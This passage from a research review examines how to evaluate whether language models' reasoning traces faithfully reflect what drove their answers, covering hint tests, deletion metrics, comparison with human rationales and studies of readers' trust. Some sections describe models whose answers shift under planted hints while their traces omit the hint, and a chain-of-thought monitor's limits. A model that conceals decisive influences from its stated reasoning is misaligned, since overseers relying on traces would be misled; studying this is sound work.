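Here n is the number of sampled traces whose answer changed to the hinted one, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n. For one model, faithful@16 reached nearly 0.9 with the professor hint, and Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with k as a sign of incompleteness. But the formula produces such increases even when few traces mention the hint. If only 10 of 100 do, faithful@1 is 0.10 and faithful@16 is 0.84. The metadata and black-square hints showed little increase, which may be because the models almost never mentioned them. A user normally reads one trace, so faithful@1 is the relevant figure.

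The experiments show that a trace can fail a hint test and still be relevant to the answer. They don't show that such a trace explains why the answer changed. Under Barez and colleagues' conditions, a trace that omits a decisive hint is incomplete even if it is causally relevant. The judge that looked for mentions of the hint was inaccurate, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%, but the comparison with other tests held up when Zaman and Srivastava used only traces that contained none of the hint's words.

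### Looking for a known right answer

These disputes would be easier to settle if researchers had some traces they knew to be faithful or unfaithful. Chua and Evans tested cues because a model's inner reasoning may be too complex to determine. Expert labels are one substitute, but experts too see only the text and the model's behaviour. The meaning of the labels can also be unclear. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that one benchmark's documentation did not match its data on what four label codes meant.

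Researchers can also use tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* credits this idea to Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026), but cautions that it works only for tasks built for the purpose. Another option is to train a model to decide for known reasons. Hase and Potts describe work from 2025 by Plunkett and colleagues, who asked models to report preferences that the researchers already knew, such as preferences between imaginary flats. This gives researchers a correct answer to check against about which features matter to a model, but not about the computation that combines them.

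*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trains small transformers (the type of network behind language models) on a synthetic task with one intermediate step. When the reasoning in the training data contained few errors, the models worked step by step. Above a certain error level, they began to skip the intermediate step, and changing the written reasoning barely affected their answers. Because the researchers controlled the number of errors, they could link unfaithful reasoning to a cause, but results from models this small may not carry over to models that answer exam questions.

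Studying the internal activity of a full-sized model has not provided the missing standard either. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models hints from an authority and used a monitor to identify which answers had changed. The monitor succeeded on a small set of cases, but so did a rule that used only the final answer, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning traces helped. Seven analyses of the model's internal activity did not isolate a compact mechanism behind the changes. The mechanism may be spread across the network, or the methods may have missed it, so we still don't know whether the traces were faithful.

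## Comparing model reasoning with human rationales

Nobody can look up what produced a model's answer, but a person who knows the subject can usually explain why an answer is right. Researchers therefore also compare a model's stated reasons with a human rationale. This comparison tests plausibility more than faithfulness, since even trace D would match most people's solution to the question about Maya's pens.

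### Highlights and written explanations

Human rationales can be highlights, which are words in the input that support the answer, or free text, in which the annotator explains the answer in their own words. The e-SNLI dataset, released in 2018, adds both to the NLI training set SNLI. According to *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* (2023), crowd workers highlighted the words they considered crucial and wrote one explanation for each training example and three for each development and test example.

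*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets with human highlights into one format. The datasets include e-SNLI, film reviews and claims to check against a source. Which words annotators highlight depends partly on their instructions. In e-SNLI, annotators had to mark at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair, but could mark words only in the second sentence of a neutral pair.

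Researchers usually score highlights with the F1 defined earlier, with the human-marked words as the correct answer. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from e-SNLI with two contradictory sentences, "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" and "There are ten children playing", where the human highlight is "Five" and "ten".

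| Model | Words it chose | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Five, children, ten, children | 2 ÷ 4 | 2 ÷ 2 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | children, ten | 1 ÷ 2 | 1 ÷ 2 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3-8B | children, playing | 0 ÷ 2 | 0 ÷ 2 | 0 |

DeYoung and colleagues also score whole phrases. Two phrases match if they have more than half of their combined words in common, counting shared words once. "Five children" and "Five" share one word out of two, exactly half, so they don't match. Mistral's highlights would get 0 by this measure, although they contain both of the words that matter.

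People don't fully agree on highlights either. In ERASER, the F1 between annotators and the reference highlights ranged from 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about long Wikipedia articles, to 0.87 on the fact-checking set FEVER. A model with an F1 of 0.65 would therefore match a person on BoolQ but do much worse than one on FEVER. Agreement is somewhat inflated for some datasets, including e-SNLI, because each annotator's own highlights counted towards the majority used as the reference.

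### Deleting the highlighted words

To test whether a model relied on the words in its rationale, DeYoung and colleagues delete them, then try keeping only them:

comprehensiveness = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | text without the rationale)

sufficiency = P(answer | whole text) − P(answer | rationale alone)

Suppose a model is 90% confident that a film review is positive. Without the highlighted words, its confidence drops to 30%, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. With only those words, its confidence is 85%, so sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful rationale should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because the model should lose little confidence when it sees only the words it relied on.

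Some explanation methods score every word instead of selecting a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues average the two measures over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They measure agreement with people by the area under a precision–recall curve, which is higher when the words people marked rank near the top. The table compares two of these methods, attention and LIME, on two datasets. Attention uses the weight the model gives each word when combining information from the words. LIME makes many altered copies of the text and fits a simple formula to the model's answers on them.

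| Dataset | Method | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Film reviews | Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| e-SNLI | Attention | 0.395 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| e-SNLI | LIME | 0.513 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| e-SNLI | Random scores | 0.357 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

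Attention and LIME both explain the same model's predictions. On film reviews, attention matches human rationales more closely, but deleting the words LIME ranks highest changes the model's confidence more. Attention matched human rationales better than LIME on five of the seven datasets, while LIME did better on both deletion measures on all seven. LIME has an advantage on these measures because it also finds important words by altering the text. Even so, agreement with human rationales doesn't predict the result of the deletion test.

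A model built in two parts makes the same point without any deletion. One part selects words and the other answers from those words alone, so DeYoung and colleagues regard its rationales as faithful by construction. When such a model learned from film reviews without seeing human highlights, it classified reviews with a macro-F1 of 0.920, but the word-level F1 between its highlights and people's was only 0.322. The answering part really did use those words. (Why the selecting part chose them is another matter.)

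Human highlights can do badly on deletion tests. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) gives the example of a Wikipedia comment with two insults, only one of which the annotator marked. Deleting the marked insult lowered the model's confidence that the comment was an attack by only 0.001, because the other insult was still there. In comments that attack nobody, annotators had nothing to mark. The model classified empty text as harmless by default, so these empty highlights looked almost perfectly sufficient.

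Carton and colleagues correct for such defaults by comparing each score with the effect of deleting the whole text. If deleting everything lowers the model's confidence by 0.4 and deleting the highlight lowers it by 0.3, normalised comprehensiveness is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75. They also found that, on five of six datasets, the same human highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, their most accurate model, than for much simpler models. Deletion scores therefore depend heavily on the model, so comparing them between models can be misleading.

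### Agreement and faithfulness in language models

Fayyaz and colleagues measured how well language models' rationales agree with human ones and how faithful they are, using e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a small set of biographies in which the task is to name the person's medical occupation. To obtain rationales, they prompted the model to list the most important words, and separately calculated each word's importance from the model's attention weights or gradients (how strongly a small change to the word's representation would affect the output). With each method, they selected as many words as people had marked. To test faithfulness, they masked the selected words and counted how often the model's answer changed.

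The table shows two cases, one before the researchers trained the model on the task and one after.

| Model and dataset | Source of the words | F1 with people (%) | Answers that changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, MedicalBios, before training | Prompting | 49.8 | 20.6 |
| | Gradients | 36.5 | 37.4 |
| | Random | 22.0 | 15.9 |
| | People | 100 | 50.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, e-SNLI, after training | Prompting | 30.0 | 22.3 |
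| | Gradients × input | 49.2 | 46.0 |
| | Random | 26.5 | 28.3 |
| | People | 100 | 51.0 |

On MedicalBios, the words Llama-2 listed resembled human choices much more than the words picked out by gradients did, but masking Llama-2's words changed far fewer answers. On e-SNLI, masking the words Llama-3 listed changed fewer answers than masking random words. In both cases, masking the words people had marked changed the most answers, which suggests that a model competent at a task often relies on the same words as people do, even if it can't list them.

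Fayyaz and colleagues conclude that internal methods are more faithful than prompting. After training, the best of three internal methods beat prompting in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but the best method was picked separately for each combination, and some of the differences were tiny. On MedicalBios, the difference for Llama-3 was about three examples. Before training, prompting had beaten every internal method on that dataset, changing 36.9% of Llama-3's answers compared with 28.8% for the best internal method.

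The masking test also fails when the model is bad at the task. Before training, Mistral-7B and Llama-2 scored close to chance on e-SNLI and heavily favoured particular labels. Masking every word in the input changed none of their answers, so the test could not show whether any rationale was faithful. Fayyaz and colleagues suspect this is why earlier studies found that faithfulness varied so much between models and tasks.

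Overlap scores have a similar problem with long highlights. On FEVER, randomly chosen words had an F1 of 33.9%, higher than any of the three open models scored when prompted before training. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) includes a random baseline and describes agreement with human rationales as a measure of plausibility.

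It is unclear whether more accurate models agree more with people. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) reports a strong correlation between accuracy and agreement with human highlights, but DeYoung and colleagues found no strong relation. Fayyaz and colleagues found that the relation depended on the source of the rationale. As Llama-3 improved on e-SNLI, rationales drawn from its gradients agreed more with human rationales, but the words it listed agreed less, and their F1 fell from 43% to 30%.

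Some later work questions the deletion tests. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit a model's explanations of its own answers, partly because the model's sensitivity makes it hard to treat similar inputs as comparable. Fayyaz and colleagues concede that text with masked words is unlike what the model normally reads. Researchers still use deletion tests. For example, *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026) applies matched deletion tests to language models that score teaching from long classroom transcripts. But the prediction experiments by Mayne and colleagues, described in the previous section, were more favourable to models' explanations of themselves.

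### Comparing free text with a reference

A reasoning trace is free text, so an evaluator can't just count highlighted words. Suppose an expert's solution to Maya's problem matches trace A: "4 × 3 = 12. 20 − 12 = 8." Trace B has 14 instead of 12. Another correct solution subtracts £3 for each pen: "20 − 3 − 3 − 3 − 3 = 8."

Word overlap is the oldest method. BLEU counts short runs of words that also appear in the reference, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. If each number and symbol counts as a word, trace B and the reference each have ten words and share eight, so trace B's F1 is 0.80. Repeated subtraction has eleven words and shares five with the reference, so its precision is 5 ÷ 11, its recall is 5 ÷ 10 and its F1 is 0.48, much lower than the score for trace B, which is wrong.

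Two explanations can express the same reasoning in different words. *Formal Proofs as Structured Explanations* says this makes automatic scoring against e-SNLI's written explanations unreliable, so researchers instead compare 50 to 100 explanations by hand.

ROSCOE's reference-based scores use embedding similarity, which handles synonyms better. But trace B is about the same pens and money as the reference, and changing one number may hardly affect its embedding.

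Entailment can detect the conflict. An NLI model checks whether the language model's rationale entails the human one, and so covers everything in it, and whether the human rationale entails the language model's, which would mean that the language model has added nothing unsupported. The human rationale already gives the total as 12, so the NLI model can reject 14 without doing any multiplication. This is closer to the task NLI models did well on in REVEAL, comparing one claim with one passage. Repeated subtraction is harder because the human rationale doesn't include taking off £3 at a time, so an NLI model would probably label that step neutral. A remark that pens are cheaper by the dozen would also fail, even if true, because the human rationale doesn't entail it.

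An LLM judge can instead take the expert's points one by one and look for each in the model's rationale:

coverage = expert points found in the rationale ÷ all expert points

Suppose the two points are "the pens cost £12" and "the change is £8". A careful judge would find only the second point in trace B, giving a coverage of 0.5. A trace that uses repeated subtraction also reaches £8 without stating the total, so it could get 0.5 too. Coverage is a form of recall, so it doesn't penalise extra claims. A trace that contained both points along with several false claims could still get 1.

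### The Alignment Score

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, compare the structure of two traces instead of their content. For every pair of steps within a trace, an NLI model estimates the probabilities of entailment, contradiction and neutral. The entropy of these probabilities measures how uncertain the NLI model is about the pair:

H(i, j) = −(p_E log₂ p_E + p_C log₂ p_C + p_N log₂ p_N)

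The entropies form a matrix, in which row i and column j hold the value for steps i and j. The method builds one matrix for the model's trace and another for a reference trace with the same number of steps. It takes the values above the diagonal of each matrix and divides them by their total, so that each list adds up to 1. If r is the reference's list, p is the model's and m is the average of the two, then:

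D = ½ KL(r ‖ m) + ½ KL(p ‖ m)

Alignment Score = (1 − D) × 100

KL(r ‖ m) is the sum of rₖ log₂(rₖ ÷ mₖ) over all pairs. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in CIR, but here it compares two lists.

Three statements make three pairs. If the reference's entropies for these pairs are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4 bits, dividing each by their sum gives the list 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. If the model's entropies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8 bits, its list is 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50. D between the two lists is then about 0.06, and the Alignment Score is about 94.

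Entropy measures how evenly the NLI model spreads probability across the labels, regardless of which label is most likely. A 90% probability of entailment, with 5% for each other label, gives 0.57 bits, and so does a 90% probability of contradiction. A trace whose steps contradict one another can therefore score as well as one whose steps support one another. The division also removes the overall level of uncertainty, so doubling every entropy leaves the score unchanged.

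Two statements form only one pair, so each list contains only the number 1, D is 0, and the score is 100. Traces A and B, which both have two steps, would get 100 against any two-step reference. Wang and colleagues describe this shortest case (one step and a conclusion) as uninformative, but they report averages of 75 to 82 for it, so their calculation must differ from the published formula.

The reference also belongs to a different question from the one the model has to answer. The model receives a reference trace and its question as a worked example, with instructions to solve a new problem in the same style and in exactly the same number of steps. In the paper's illustration, the example is about thunder and lightning, and the new question is why ice floats. A high score therefore means the model reproduced a pattern, not that it gave the reasons an expert would give for that answer.

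A language model such as GPT-4o wrote the references that Wang and colleagues call "human-preferred". A program discarded those with wrong answers, another language model ranked the rest, and people inspected 5% of the top-ranked ones. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, described its references as human-written. It also used a different divergence, and rejected the one in the newer paper on the grounds that it could smooth over small but critical mismatches.

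### What a correlation with accuracy adds

Across eight models, the average Alignment Score correlated with accuracy at 0.88 on the competition problems of MATH, 0.83 on GPQA and 0.87 on MMLU. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the score reliably reflects reasoning quality. The correlations show that the score isn't noise, but the models range from Falcon-7B, which scored 0.01 on MATH, to DeepSeek-R1, which scored 0.97. Over that range, almost anything that improves with general ability would correlate with accuracy, including how well a model follows a requested format.

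As with *TRACE*, the correlation doesn't show whether the score is useful when the reasoning and the answer differ in quality. A more informative test would have people label which traces with correct answers contain bad reasoning, then check whether those traces get lower scores.

Another experiment in the paper comes closer to separating the two. For each three-step problem, the model wrote several traces and the researchers kept the one with the highest Alignment Score. Compared with a majority vote, this raised the average score by 8.0 points but accuracy by only 0.57 percentage points. Falcon-7B and DeepSeek-R1 also differ by 8.0 points in average score, but within a single model an increase of that size barely improved accuracy.

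Even the 0.57-point gain may be due to chance, because Wang and colleagues also report a gain of 0.38 points for a variant that can change accuracy only when votes are tied. In that variant, the majority vote determines the answer, and the score only selects which of the traces that reached that answer to show.

The variant provides better evidence that the score measures something besides accuracy, because it mostly holds the answer fixed. Language models acting as judges preferred the traces it selected. In one comparison, they judged its traces more coherent in 28.5% of cases and the vote's traces more coherent in 12.0%, and called the rest ties. The direction was the same with three judges and three NLI models. But the differences in average rating were small, at most about 0.3 on a ten-point scale, and no human readers took part.

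### Expert rationales in medicine

In *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025) validated their score for model reasoning against experts instead of accuracy. Their dataset, MedThink-Bench, has 500 hard questions from ten public sources, covering ten areas such as diagnosis, treatment and ethics. Two physicians wrote out the reasoning for each question step by step, and a third settled disagreements. GPT-4o-mini then judged the rationales of twelve models by their coverage of the expert steps. It compared each expert step with the model's whole rationale, so the model could write its steps in any order and at any level of detail.

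The table shows how well several automatic scores agreed with medical experts' assessments of the same rationales. The middle column gives correlations over individual questions, and the last column compares the ranking of the twelve models based on each score with the experts' ranking.

| Score | Correlation with experts | Agreement on ranking (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap and embedding similarity | −0.17 to 0.45 | −0.39 to 0 |
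| Judge without the expert steps | 0.01 to 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Judge with the expert steps | 0.68 to 0.87 | 0.88 |

The similarity scores could rank models in almost the reverse order. Med42-70B had the lowest score from the experts but the highest BERTScore, a metric that compares word embeddings. HuatuoGPT-o1-70B, one of the three best models at reasoning, had the lowest BERTScore. Without the expert steps, the judge's scores were lenient, with every model averaging between 0.82 and 0.91.

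The judge and the experts may have agreed partly because they used the same checklist. Zhou and colleagues describe the experts' task in two ways. In one, the experts decided for themselves which steps a question required and counted how many the model had included. In the other, they looked for the steps already listed in the dataset, which the judge also used. If the experts worked from that list, the high correlation shows that GPT-4o-mini can check for the listed steps much as a physician does, but not that the list captures everything that matters in the reasoning.

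The choice of judge had little effect among capable models, whose scores for Llama-3.3-70B's rationales ranged from 0.522 to 0.553. Three much smaller judges scored them between 0.704 and 0.891. GPT-4o-mini took 52 minutes and cost about $0.80, while the experts took nearly 62 hours. However, GPT-4o-mini sometimes gave credit for an idea that the evaluated model had considered and later rejected.

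The models ranked very differently on reasoning than on accuracy. OpenAI's o3 answered the most questions correctly, 69.2%, compared with 49.0% for HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and 38.4% for Google's MedGemma-27B. But both scored higher than o3 on reasoning, and MedGemma ranked first, with an expert score of 0.759. Across all models, the correlation between accuracy and the experts' reasoning scores averaged 0.44.

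Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with partly valid reasoning. Partly valid reasoning must be very common in MedGemma's wrong answers. Even if its right answers covered every expert step, its wrong answers would have to cover about 61% of the steps on average to produce a score of 0.759. Coverage gives every step equal weight, so a rationale that lists the symptoms, explains the mechanism and then picks the wrong one of two similar diseases can still score well. Coverage also favours models that write more, and o3 may have left out obvious steps. The result is a good reason to report both scores, though it is only weak evidence for trusting MedGemma over o3 with a patient.

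### More than one valid route

Even a reference without mistakes gives only one way to justify an answer. For example, Maya's change can also be found by adding the £6 price of the two more pens she could have bought to the £2 that would be left over. Neither this solution nor repeated subtraction contains the expert's "12", so both would be penalised by any score based on closeness to a single reference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the Alignment Score may favour some styles of reasoning over others that are equally valid. The reference can also be worse than the model's explanation. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) notes that people have sometimes judged models' explanations to be better than those of crowd workers. In such cases, imitating the reference would make an explanation worse.

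Highlights have a similar problem, because an annotator may stop after marking enough words to justify the label, and a model that selects different but equally good evidence then loses precision. DeYoung and colleagues had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in some of the test data for three datasets, which removes much of this unfairness when the evidence is in the text.

For free text, an evaluator can collect several references and keep the best match:

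score = highest similarity to any reference

Averaging a trace's scores across references would be a mistake, because a perfect solution by repeated subtraction would lose marks for differing from the multiplication. e-SNLI has three explanations per test example, which allows scoring against several references, though three people may well give the same explanation in different words. If the best match counts, adding references can only raise a trace's score, even when the trace is wrong. Adding repeated subtraction as a reference would raise that solution's score, but trace B would still get 0.80 for its word overlap with the original reference.

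The evaluator can also limit the list to what any correct solution must establish. For Maya's problem, the required points could be that four pens at £3 each come out of £20, and that £8 is left. All the correct routes satisfy both points, but a lenient judge might also pass trace B, since it multiplies 4 by 3, subtracts the result from £20 and arrives at £8. The original point, "the pens cost £12", caught the error because it was tied to one route. An evaluator who uses points that fit every correct route therefore also needs to check that each step is valid, using one of the methods described earlier. When a trace has low coverage but no detectable error, a person should read it before anyone marks it down, since it may contain a solution the expert didn't think of.

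## Errors in human rationales and in readers' judgements

A model's rationale can also differ from the expert's because the expert made a mistake. In *Do Natural Language Explanations Represent Valid Logical Arguments?*, Valentino, Pratt-Hartmann and Freitas (2021) tested whether the human explanations in three standard datasets prove the answers they accompany, and found that on average 57.7% did not.

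### Human explanations as arguments

Two of the datasets, WorldTree and QASC, contain multiple-choice science questions. The third is e-SNLI, from which they used only entailment examples. They checked each explanation in three steps:

1. Write the item as premises and a conclusion. The premises are the explanation plus anything the question takes as given, and the conclusion is the question with the right answer filled in.
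2. Translate the premises and conclusion into first-order logic by hand.
3. Decide whether the premises entail the conclusion, and assign the explanation to one of five classes.

| Class | WorldTree (%) | QASC (%) | e-SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, every premise needed | 12.2 | 17.6 | 31.4 |
| Valid, some premises not needed | 26.5 | 7.8 | 31.4 |
| Invalid, but a plausible extra premise would fix it | 38.8 | 21.6 | 17.6 |
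| Invalid, with an identifiable logical error | 6.1 | 17.6 | 9.8 |
| No discernible argument | 16.3 | 35.3 | 9.8 |

"A violin is an instrument" is a valid explanation of why a woman playing the violin is playing an instrument. The explanation for a WorldTree question about bean plants is incomplete. The question asks which trait is not affected by changes in the environment, and the answer is seed type. The explanation states that seed type is inherited, that inherited characteristics are the opposite of acquired ones, and that the environment affects acquired characteristics. Even if the last statement is read charitably to mean *only* acquired characteristics, the argument still needs a premise connecting a change in the environment with the environment itself. Valentino and colleagues therefore put it in the third class.

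Few people would call that a bad explanation, since writers normally leave out what readers can supply. The last two classes are more serious, and they cover 53% of the QASC explanations, compared with 22% for WorldTree and 20% for e-SNLI. One QASC explanation states that chordates and vertebrates both have a closed circulatory system, and concludes that chordates belong to the vertebrates. Sharing a feature doesn't put one group inside the other, and the conclusion is also backwards, because vertebrates are a kind of chordate. Each QASC explanation consists of just two facts from a fixed collection, so the high rate may reflect the format as much as the annotators' reasoning.

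The rates are rough. Valentino and colleagues describe samples of 100 explanations per dataset, but every published percentage matches a whole number out of 49 or 51, so each rate seems to be based on about 50 explanations. When two annotators classified the same example, they chose the same class about 72% of the time.

A valid explanation can still be unhelpful. Half of the valid e-SNLI arguments contained unnecessary premises, often because the explanation only repeated the conclusion. About 27% of the WorldTree explanations and 49% of the QASC ones gave no reason to prefer the right answer over another plausible option.

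### Checking each step of a human derivation

Ansari and Liza (2026), in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, examined longer arguments one step at a time. They used P-FOLIO, which adds human-written derivations to the logic problems in FOLIO. Each step makes a claim and cites premises or earlier steps as support. FOLIO already has logical formulas for its premises and conclusions, so only the steps needed translating. OpenAI's o3-mini translated them, with instructions not to correct mistakes, and the solver Z3 checked each step against its citations.

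One problem includes these premises about computer monitors:

- Premise 2: All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices. ∀x (LabMonitor(x) → Discounted(x))
- Premise 3: If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p. ∀x (Discounted(x) → 1080p(x))
- Premise 5: The LG34 is in the lab. LabMonitor(LG34)

The answer key marks the statement "LG34 is not 1080p" as false, so the derivation has to prove that the LG34 is 1080p.

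| Step | Claim | Cited support | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | LG34 is cheaper than its original price | Premises 5 and 2 | Discounted(LG34) |
| D2 | LG34 has a resolution of 1080p | D1 and premise 3 | 1080p(LG34) |

Premises 5 and 2 can't both be true unless the LG34 is discounted, so D1 passes. D2 passes in the same way, and because it is also the required conclusion, the whole derivation passes.

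If D1 had cited only premise 2, it would have failed. Premise 2 applies to monitors in the lab, and premise 5 is needed to establish that the LG34 is one of them. Without premise 5, Z3 could find a situation in which every lab monitor is discounted but the LG34 is in another building and isn't discounted.

Ansari and Liza started with 871 derivations and kept 386. They dropped most of the others because the dataset's own formulas were unusable. A program couldn't parse the formulas for 105 problems, and in another 354 the formalised premises didn't entail the answer in the key.

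The 386 derivations contain 1,514 steps:

| Outcome | Steps |
|---|---|
| No usable translation | 143 |
| Translated but not checked, mostly because a cited step was missing | 66 |
| Followed from the cited support | 1,075 |
| Did not follow from the cited support | 230 |

Of the 386 derivations, 202 (52.3%) met all the criteria. Ansari and Liza warn that this figure does not measure how accurately people reason. Z3 passed 82.4% of the steps it checked, and a derivation has three or four such steps on average. If step failures were independent, they alone would reduce the pass rate for whole derivations to about half.

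### Incomplete citations and false claims

When Ansari and Liza rechecked the 230 failing steps against all of each problem's original premises, 191 followed. In one of these, the rationale's writer concluded that some German politician had belonged to both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag, and cited the premise that Heinrich Schmidt had belonged to both but not the premise that he was a German politician.

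When a step in a human rationale makes a correct claim but cites only one of the two premises it depends on, a model that makes the same claim will still agree with the reference. But if an evaluator also compares the premises cited for each step, a model that correctly cites both will appear to have cited one too many. A false claim in the rationale does more damage because the evaluation then penalises a model for reasoning correctly.

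Ansari and Liza read the other 39 steps by hand and found three sources of failure:

- Human reasoning errors (21 steps). One premise denies that "As It Was" by Harry Styles is both classical music that Max listens to and from the 12th century. The author concluded that it was neither. But denying that two things are both true leaves open that one of them is, so the premises don't establish that the song isn't from the 12th century, although in reality it isn't.
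- Translation errors (11 steps). A premise says that Wildfeed exists as an unannounced program, and the author concluded that Wildfeed is a program. The dataset's formula treats "Wildfeed" as a property, but o3-mini treated it as the name of a thing, so the two formulas didn't connect.
- Dataset errors (7 steps). A premise calls Bob a businessman, but its formula says only that he is a business person. The author's correct claim that Bob is a businessman therefore failed.

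The 21 human errors amount to 1.6% of the steps Z3 checked. The true rate could be higher, because the second check passes any claim that follows from the premises, even if the author reached it by a bad argument. It also leaves out steps that had no translation.

### The method's own errors

Ansari and Liza read 50 of the 1,075 passing steps to find out how often a pass depended on a bad translation. They judged 46 of the translations faithful (92%, 95% confidence interval 81.2% to 96.8%). Of the other four, three were stronger than the author's claim and one changed its meaning.

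Translating a claim too strongly doesn't by itself cause a false pass. If the cited premises are translated accurately and entail the stronger claim, they also entail the weaker one. However, it can cause an error later if another step relies on the part that the author never claimed. The translation that changed the meaning is more worrying because it may have caused a step to pass that should have failed.

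At a rate of one case in 50, about 20 of the 1,075 passing steps would be affected, as many as the human errors the study found, but with a sample this small the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about four to more than 100. The method is therefore better for picking out steps for a person to read than for estimating how often people reason badly. The audit also covered only passing steps, so it doesn't show how many of the 191 incomplete citations were mistranslations.

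### Rationales that change readers' minds

People also make mistakes when they judge model-written reasoning. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's arguments could change people's views on everyday matters, which they can judge without expert help. They took 100 questions from two commonsense datasets, Social IQa and CommonsenseQA, and paired each with its right answer and one wrong answer. GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against each answer. People rated how plausible the answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), after reading one or both arguments. The table shows the average difference between these 3,000 ratings and earlier ratings given without any argument.

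| Argument shown | Right answers, Social IQa | Right answers, CommonsenseQA | Wrong answers, Social IQa | Wrong answers, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | −0.26 | −0.44 | +0.47 | +0.45 |
| Against | −1.39 | −1.08 | −0.49 | −0.45 |
| Both | −0.75 | −0.65 | +0.05 | −0.17 |

Every kind of argument made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. Without arguments, right answers scored about 1.8 points higher than wrong ones on Social IQa and 1.9 points higher on CommonsenseQA. With arguments, the gap was at most 1.0 points on Social IQa and 1.5 on CommonsenseQA.

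Oddly, arguments for right answers lowered those answers' ratings. Palta and colleagues suggest that when someone argues that an obvious answer is "plausible", readers take it to be no more than plausible. The new raters may instead have been more cautious than the earlier ones, but that can't explain the difference between the new groups. Wrong answers on Social IQa averaged 2.81 with an argument for them and 1.85 with one against. An annotator who reads a model's rationale before judging its answer is therefore not an independent check on that answer.

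### What preferences reflect

Developers often ask people which of two responses they prefer. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* examines which attributes of the responses explain these choices, using mathematical and logical questions from two public collections, Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. Three language models, and separately three of the paper's authors, scored the responses on 12 attributes. The researchers trained a program to predict people's choices from these scores, then measured how much each attribute contributed to the predictions.

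Overall, the best predictors were correctness, completeness and plausibility. The paper defines plausibility as whether a rationale seems believable "regardless of truth". Plausibility was among the top five attributes on Chatbot Arena whoever did the scoring, but on MT-Bench only when GPT-4o did.

The result doesn't show that people prefer a convincing rationale to a correct one. The two qualities usually occur together, and a judge that rates a rationale as correct will probably also rate it as believable. Researchers would need to test this on pairs in which the more convincing rationale is the wrong one. Until they do, a preference is at best indirect evidence that the reasoning is valid.

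### Whether traces help readers judge answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether a trace helps people decide if an answer is right. They recruited 125 high-school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were correct and four were incorrect.

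One of the five groups of 25 saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either R1's full trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the arguments after R1 had answered.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Correct judgements (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
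| Full trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces make people accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct, and that only the two-sided arguments improve people's judgement. The first claim fits the one-sided argument, which raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, but not the full trace, which raised acceptance of right answers by almost 15 percentage points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Readers also judged answers correctly as often with the full trace as with the two-sided arguments. On problems they said they couldn't solve, their judgements were correct slightly more often with the trace (58.9%) than with the two-sided arguments (56.7%), compared with 46.7% when they saw the answer alone.

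All these differences are uncertain, because each group made about 200 judgements and chance could account for a gap of six or seven points in accuracy. The safest conclusion is that a trace helped readers a little at most, and that they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers.

Readers were poor judges of whether a trace had helped them. When they found it helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, compared with 35.6% and 66.7% when they didn't. They found the one-sided argument helpful most often (83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the trace), although it came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer.

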